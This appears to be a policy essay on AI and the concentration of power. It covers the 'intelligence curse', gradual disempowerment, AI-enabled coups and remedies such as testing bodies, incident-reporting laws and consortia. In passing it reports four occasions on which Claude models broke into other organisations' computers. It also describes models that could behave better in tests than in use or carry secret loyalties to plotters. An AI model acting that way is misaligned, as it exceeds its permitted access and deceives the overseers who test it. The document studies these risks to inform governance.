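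Oil money does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had oil income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Position papers on AI sometimes leave out this variation.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, wrongly states that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

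The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that some oil-rich states provide generous public services because their rulers, like Oman's, feared an uprising and wanted to prevent it. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear. If so, the intelligence curse depends on who controls force as well as on where the state gets its money.

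Researchers on oil have mostly studied whether dictatorships become democracies, but the intelligence curse is also a prediction about existing democracies. Oil seems to have done much less harm in those countries. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and Drago and Laine acknowledge a 2019 study that found countries with fairly strong democracies avoided political damage after discovering oil. They answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway was when it found oil. They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because it will not run out and could replace the officials and soldiers an oil state still needs.

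The history of the oil companies raises another doubt. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to hold back democracy when governments took the profits from the companies. AI firms and their suppliers still keep most of the money AI brings in. If that continued while wages collapsed, the state would be short of money and dependent on the firms. A tax on AI would solve that problem, but it would also give the state the kind of income that could lead to the intelligence curse.

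### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without anyone taking it from them. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
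3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies can use wealth to change laws, and the new laws can bring them more wealth.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people will eventually be unable to influence them, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

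The second claim is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A café opens where people want coffee and can buy it with their wages, and nobody has to vote for this arrangement or enforce it.

A government could weaken its citizens' influence through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose it automates the tax office to reduce errors, then benefit claims to clear a backlog, and then much of its police work to cut crime. Voters may welcome every step. But a later government that wants to do something most citizens hate will need far fewer of them to cooperate.

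Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep this process going, because companies and states that insist on human decisions will lose to those that do not. But competition is not always decisive. British mill owners warned that limiting child labour would hand their markets to foreigners, but Parliament restricted it in 1833, and Britain remained the leading industrial power for decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, these scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and changing attitudes. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a healthy bank will fail can start a run that ruins it, and fear of losing power to AI could cause major conflict before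 the AI arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

History offers some support for this objection. In the late nineteenth century, when large corporations dominated American business, farmers, workers and reformers organised against them. Kabaservice points to the antitrust laws, progressive taxes and basic welfare measures that followed, and the 1911 break-up of the oil company Standard Oil. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local and state ballot measure about them.

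However, the farmers and workers of that period could withhold food and labour that the country needed. If AI gradually took that leverage away, as Kulveit and colleagues argue it would, resistance would have to succeed while people still had it. Jedlička's objection is therefore a reason to think the public is less likely to lose power without resisting, but it does not show that the public would win the resulting conflict.

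Gradual disempowerment would not necessarily benefit a technical elite. An executive who must follow an AI system's advice or lose to a competitor has the formal authority to decide but little real choice. Kulveit and colleagues think much power could pass to AI systems at the expense of people in general, including the systems' owners.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could use advanced AI to take over a state. Their argument has four steps:

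1. Taking over a state has always required the help of many people, and enough of them could refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and it might not refuse.
3. A few people could control such AI. They might be the only ones with access to it, its makers might openly build it to obey them instead of the law, or it might be secretly loyal to them.
4. Those few people could therefore take power against the wishes of almost everyone else.

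Kapp's failure in 1920 is good evidence for the first step. The second step requires AI to do only the jobs of the people whose refusal would stop the takeover. A coup could therefore become possible before full automation, so the objection that full automation is decades away is weaker here than against the intelligence curse.

But AI can refuse too. Claude has already refused some requests from government users. Plotters would have to trust their lives to a system that might disobey or expose them, and whoever trained the system would have the best chance of preventing it from doing so.

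Competition between firms makes it harder for any group to have an AI system that nobody else can match. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses of 2026 separately, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other. Open-weight models are only months behind theirs. But a lead of a few months could be enough if AI were improving very quickly.

Open models may also spread ability without spreading much power. Vincent and colleagues point out that most people may lack the capital to use them profitably. A citizens' group that can afford to run ten copies of a model cannot compete with an organisation that runs a million copies of it.

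Rivals offer less protection against a model with secret loyalties, because nobody can find a hidden purpose by reading the model's weights. The War Department's lawyers raised a similar fear about Anthropic's future models. Many engineers now work on each leading model, and any of them might notice and report a plan to give it a hidden purpose, but that protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

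A company that tried to take over would face a state that controls territory, police and an army, and the police could enter its data centres. When the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company complied at once. The state's armed power is a strong objection to the idea of a coup by an AI firm, as long as people make up the armed forces. The objection would be much weaker if the army relied on the same firm's AI to direct its weapons.

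Officials such as presidents and generals are also more plausible plotters than executives, because they already command soldiers, can make their orders look legal, and can pressure firms to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state and military leaders among the people who might attempt a coup. The state's ability to defeat an AI firm therefore does not remove the danger, because the people who control the state could also use AI to seize power.

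A firm might resist officials, as Anthropic did when it kept its two limits on military use, but the War Department soon had an agreement with OpenAI. Competition stops one firm from dictating to the state, but it also makes it easier for the state to replace a firm that refuses an order. Carvalho also describes a possible future in which security concerns turn the leading firms into partnerships with the state. Officials and executives would then have less reason to restrain each other.

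### How experts rank the risk

None of these arguments shows how likely the outcome is. The best recent evidence of what specialists think comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to famous colleagues.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion,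 or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts first assumed that nobody would take new safety measures, and then that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
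| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth by severity, but the top four are so close that their order means little. All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, and 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

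The experts' 18% estimate covers more than the chance of a coup. The study's definition of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, and a financial loss could count as a catastrophe even if no one seized power. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 25%.

The figures may be too high as well. Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

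The experts expected practical measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by about two-fifths, and from competitive dynamics by more than half. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

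## Ways to narrow the knowledge gap and divide control

Each premise in the argument about AI firms' power suggests its own remedy. Officials who can test models don't have to rely on a developer's claims, and agencies with alternatives to a company's model can bargain harder. Checks inside a firm can limit its leaders, and competition policy can increase the number of firms. But a remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, a government that trains its own frontier model depends less on companies, but it may also depend less on its citizens' cooperation.

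### Government testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded attempt to give officials their own knowledge of frontier models. It says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. According to the ministry that runs it, the institute has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). In October the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

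Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. However, it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it could do nothing when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models in September 2026. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration reversed its decision after 17 days, a wait that a bigger budget for the institute would not have shortened. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the reversal as a softer line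 on international safety work.

The American testing body has the opposite problem, with good access but little money. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. In April, one director lost the job within days of starting. The next resigned after a few months, and the centre still has no permanent head.

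NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The companies may supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the administration's priorities.

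The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear officials will suppress findings the industry dislikes. The centre has stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had also not published the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of AI tests that are kept secret.

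A statute could give testers a right to access each model and require them to publish their results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and describes "release gates", where a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress in December 2026 for a standalone AI regulator.

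A release gate would work badly if models behaved better in tests than in use. It would also give whoever controls it power over every developer. An administration that wanted to punish a company for its public statements, as a court found in Anthropic's case, could keep asking for more tests.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Three laws already require developers to tell officials things they might prefer to keep quiet.

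| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training computation that brings a model under the law | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
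| Can officials demand access to test a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Without these summaries, officials would hear about unreleased models only when a developer chose to tell them.

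The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the $1 million penalty is small. At its current rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much in under seven minutes. Under the EU's law, a fine of 3% of Anthropic's annual sales would be about $2.4 billion.

The American laws may also miss many of the models they were meant for. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, so SB 53 would require no release reports for them. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to include them. As algorithms improve, models below any fixed threshold will become more capable.

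How a reporting law defines an incident matters as much as its thresholds. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers would probably not have counted. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its records cannot miss the deadline. Requiring developers to search their records would close this gap, but officials would have to decide how thorough the searches must be.

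President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, but Congress has not written this requirement into law. Congress could also override the state laws with a weaker national one. The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three authorities, but it has been able to impose fines for only four months, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use its powers.

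### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

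SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on general employment law. In the EU, whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

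Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade employees with valuable shares to report misconduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year, so a reward scheme would need much larger fines. Automation will also leave fewer employees to witness misconduct.

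### The cost of a better-informed agency

In the earlier example, the vendor decided 72% of cases when the agency understood 20% of them, but only 36% when the agency understood 60%. The American debate about funding gives a rough idea of what that improvement might cost.

Suppose a budget of $10 million lets an agency understand 20% of its cases, and each further $10 million lets it understand 20% of the remaining ones. With n times $10 million, it understands a share of 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports on a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre, and a withdrawn amendment that would have raised this to $100 million.

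| Yearly budget | Share of cases the agency understands |
|---|---|
| $10 million (the American centre now) | 20% |
| $20 million (the bill) | 36% |
| $41 million | 60% |
| $80 million (roughly the British institute) | 83% |
| $100 million (the withdrawn amendment) | 89% |

On these assumptions, raising the share of cases the agency understands from 20% to 60% costs an extra $31 million a year. The total cost quadruples to $41 million while the number of cases understood triples, because the agency solves the easiest ones first. That total is about 0.05% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

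In the earlier example, the agency got the option it wanted in 70.4% of cases at the start and 79.6% at the end, even after allowing for the vendor making less effort. If it makes 100 major decisions a year, it gets about nine more of them right, at a cost of roughly $3.4 million for each additional one. That is cheap for decisions about national systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a faulty automated calculation to demand money from benefit claimants, cost the government about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

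Nobody has measured how quickly an agency's understanding grows with its budget. If half the cases depend on facts that only the developer has, the agency cannot get above 50% without a right to those facts, however much it spends. Hiring limits could also restrict its understanding regardless of budget. The bill in Congress caps the number of technical experts the centre may recruit on special terms. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment.

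### Alternatives to a single supplier

An agency can also protect itself by buying from more than one developer. In 1984 the US Air Force split its order for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, which had been the only supplier. Pratt & Whitney had started offering better terms once it knew a competitor was coming.

A second supplier is useful only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. If each of two hosted models has a 2% chance of being cut off in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.04%. If a single order from the US government would stop both, the chance remains close to 2%. Marciniak warns that models which look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud provider or chips. A European ministry that uses two American models in one American cloud therefore has little more protection against a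 cut-off than it would with one model.

Contracts can also give an agency the right to run a model on its own computers. Business software customers often use escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. An agency could do the same with model weights, so that it could run a hosted model itself if the supplier cut off access. But the agency would need enough chips to run the model, and the developer would worry about the weights being stolen.

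**Public computing.** Independent researchers need powerful computers to check what developers say about their models. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, at the University of Bristol in July 2025. In the United States, a House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 in favor of making the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data, permanent by law. Obernolte told the committee that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

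Isambard-AI is too small to compete at the frontier. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would occupy the whole machine for nearly a year and a half. But in about a month, Isambard-AI could perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Computing power alone would not produce a model as good as Kimi K2.5, though. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model trained with a similar amount of computation. It is much weaker, partly because the universities left out data whose owners had objected and did less of the later training that makes models good at practical tasks. If a state owns a model, no company can withdraw it, but the state still needs people who know how to train one.

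A shortage of public money can also create a new dependence on AI companies. Britain is spending £100 million on an AI laboratory to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits let the laboratory start sooner, but if its scientists build their methods around those models, they may find it hard to switch to others when the credits run out.

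### Checks inside the firms

The Brookings essay, written by a venture capitalist, proposes that AI staff press for an elected representative on the board and for works councils, bodies through which employees advise management. It argues that staff often see risks before their leaders do and have less reason to put the share price first.

In Germany's largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, although a chair from the shareholders' side can break ties. In smaller companies, employees held a third of the seats until a 1994 reform abolished those seats for new firms. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared firms founded shortly before and after the reform. Firms with worker directors invested more and paid similar wages. This supports the essay's claim that sharing power need not slow a company down, but it also suggests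 that a minority of seats changes little.

Staff directors would not always restrain a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most employees wanted him back, so a staff director would probably have voted to keep him. However, researchers have power now because they are scarce, and a legal right to a board seat could outlast that scarcity. They therefore have good reason to ask for one before AI can do their work.

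Independent directors and trustees need their own sources of information. In many clinical trials, a committee of outside experts sees which patients received the drug, while the company does not, and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation could play a similar role if they employed their own testers and saw the results before each release. They would also need members who do not run the company, and OpenAI's arrangement was weakest on this point in 2025. The voluntary accord of September 2026 calls for independent board committees, but their members will learn little if management decides what they see.

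A developer could also limit who uses an unreleased model. It might keep logs that executives cannot erase and require two separate teams to approve sensitive tasks. The US military has a similar rule for nuclear missiles, which no member of a launch crew can fire alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Similarly, a company rule can bind engineers but not a founder who can dismiss the people enforcing it, so outside inspectors would have to see the logs.

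Outside the firms, the US government has begun to restrict access to their models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. These controls apply to a model's customers and do not stop the developer's own leaders from using it, which is the greater worry for anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup.

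### Mergers, cloud and chips

Merger control has done little to limit concentration in AI because the leading firms have mostly grown without buying competitors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it. It also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in 2025 that it had no power to investigate further because Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

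Authorities could treat large hiring deals and exclusive cloud contracts as mergers. That would preserve some competitors but might deprive a start-up of the partner it needs to survive. It also would not have given authorities the usual grounds for stopping SpaceX from absorbing xAI, because combining a rocket company with an AI firm does not change the concentration of the AI market.

Access rules apply to the companies that supply computing power. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans them from charging for the switch. A stronger rule would make them sell computing power to all developers on equal terms, as railways once had to carry every customer's freight. When chips are scarce, however, someone has to decide who gets them first. A regulator in that role would need to know which projects deserve them, and the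 companies would lobby it about every decision.

Belfield proposes using the same scarcity for oversight, by letting only developers that accept regulation accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The market concentration that worries people who fear private power makes this oversight easier, because there are few firms to watch. Belfield writes that officials can focus on five to ten large companies, and that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the equipment under international nuclear export controls.

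Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous computing power. Anthropic's relatively small training runs weaken that assumption, although developers still need many chips for other work.

### A single public project, a consortium or competition

Nationalisation would end private control of frontier AI. The best argument for it is that no company would have a reason to rush a dangerous model to market, and voters could hold someone responsible for every decision. If AI became as dangerous as nuclear weapons, few people would want it in private hands. The United States put nuclear material under public ownership in 1946, when a private nuclear industry hardly existed.

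Nationalizing AI firms would be expensive now. The US Constitution requires fair payment for property that the government takes, and investors expected Anthropic alone to be worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, more than a quarter of a year's federal revenue. A government could get some of the control for much less through a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. The Trump administration took one in US Steel in 2025 when it approved the company's sale to a Japanese buyer.

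The greater objection is that one government would control everything. No supplier could refuse an order, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop its two limits, and no competing model would serve as a check on the official one. Citizens would have to rely on courts, legislators and the project's own staff. The knowledge gap would also move inside the state, because ministers would have only the project's experts to ask. The secrecy around the American testing centre suggests that such a project might not be very open.

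In a multinational consortium, several governments would share control. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would start with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. The best argument for this is that misuse would require several governments to agree. For example, if three governments each independently approved 30% of harmful projects and 90% of useful ones, all three would approve about 3% of the harmful projects and 73% of the useful ones.

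| Governments that must agree | Harmful projects that go ahead | Useful projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring more governments to agree blocks nearly all the harmful projects but also a growing share of the useful ones. The calculation overstates the protection because allies share fears and pressure one another. It also assumes that each government can enforce its veto. If the computers were in the United States and an American president could order the staff to continue, the other partners could object but not stop the project.

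Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, shows that a consortium of governments can last. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under a treaty in 1970, and the three governments still have to agree on important decisions. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons. A consortium has more people and sites to secure than a national project, and model weights are much easier to copy than a centrifuge.

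Regulated competition keeps several private developers under common rules. The best argument for it is that it gives everyone an alternative. A government can replace a firm that demands too much, a firm can survive losing a government contract, and researchers can take their doubts to a competitor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply the constitutional separation of powers to AI more generally, and want people, states, companies and AI systems to check one another so that none dominates.

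Competition can also do harm, because developers that fear falling behind may skip safety work, and each knows that a competitor may accept a contract it refuses. The rules would have to require all developers to test carefully, and would need an independent regulator with legal access to their models. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a regulator yet.

For now, regulated competition looks the safest of the three. The leading developers are close enough in capability that governments have alternatives to any one of them, and a mistake in regulating them is easier to reverse than the creation of a single project. The case for a consortium would be much stronger if one developer pulled far ahead, or if the race became so dangerous that regulation could not slow it enough. The consortium's members would need real vetoes from the start, because a government that already controlled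 the leading models would have little reason to grant them later.
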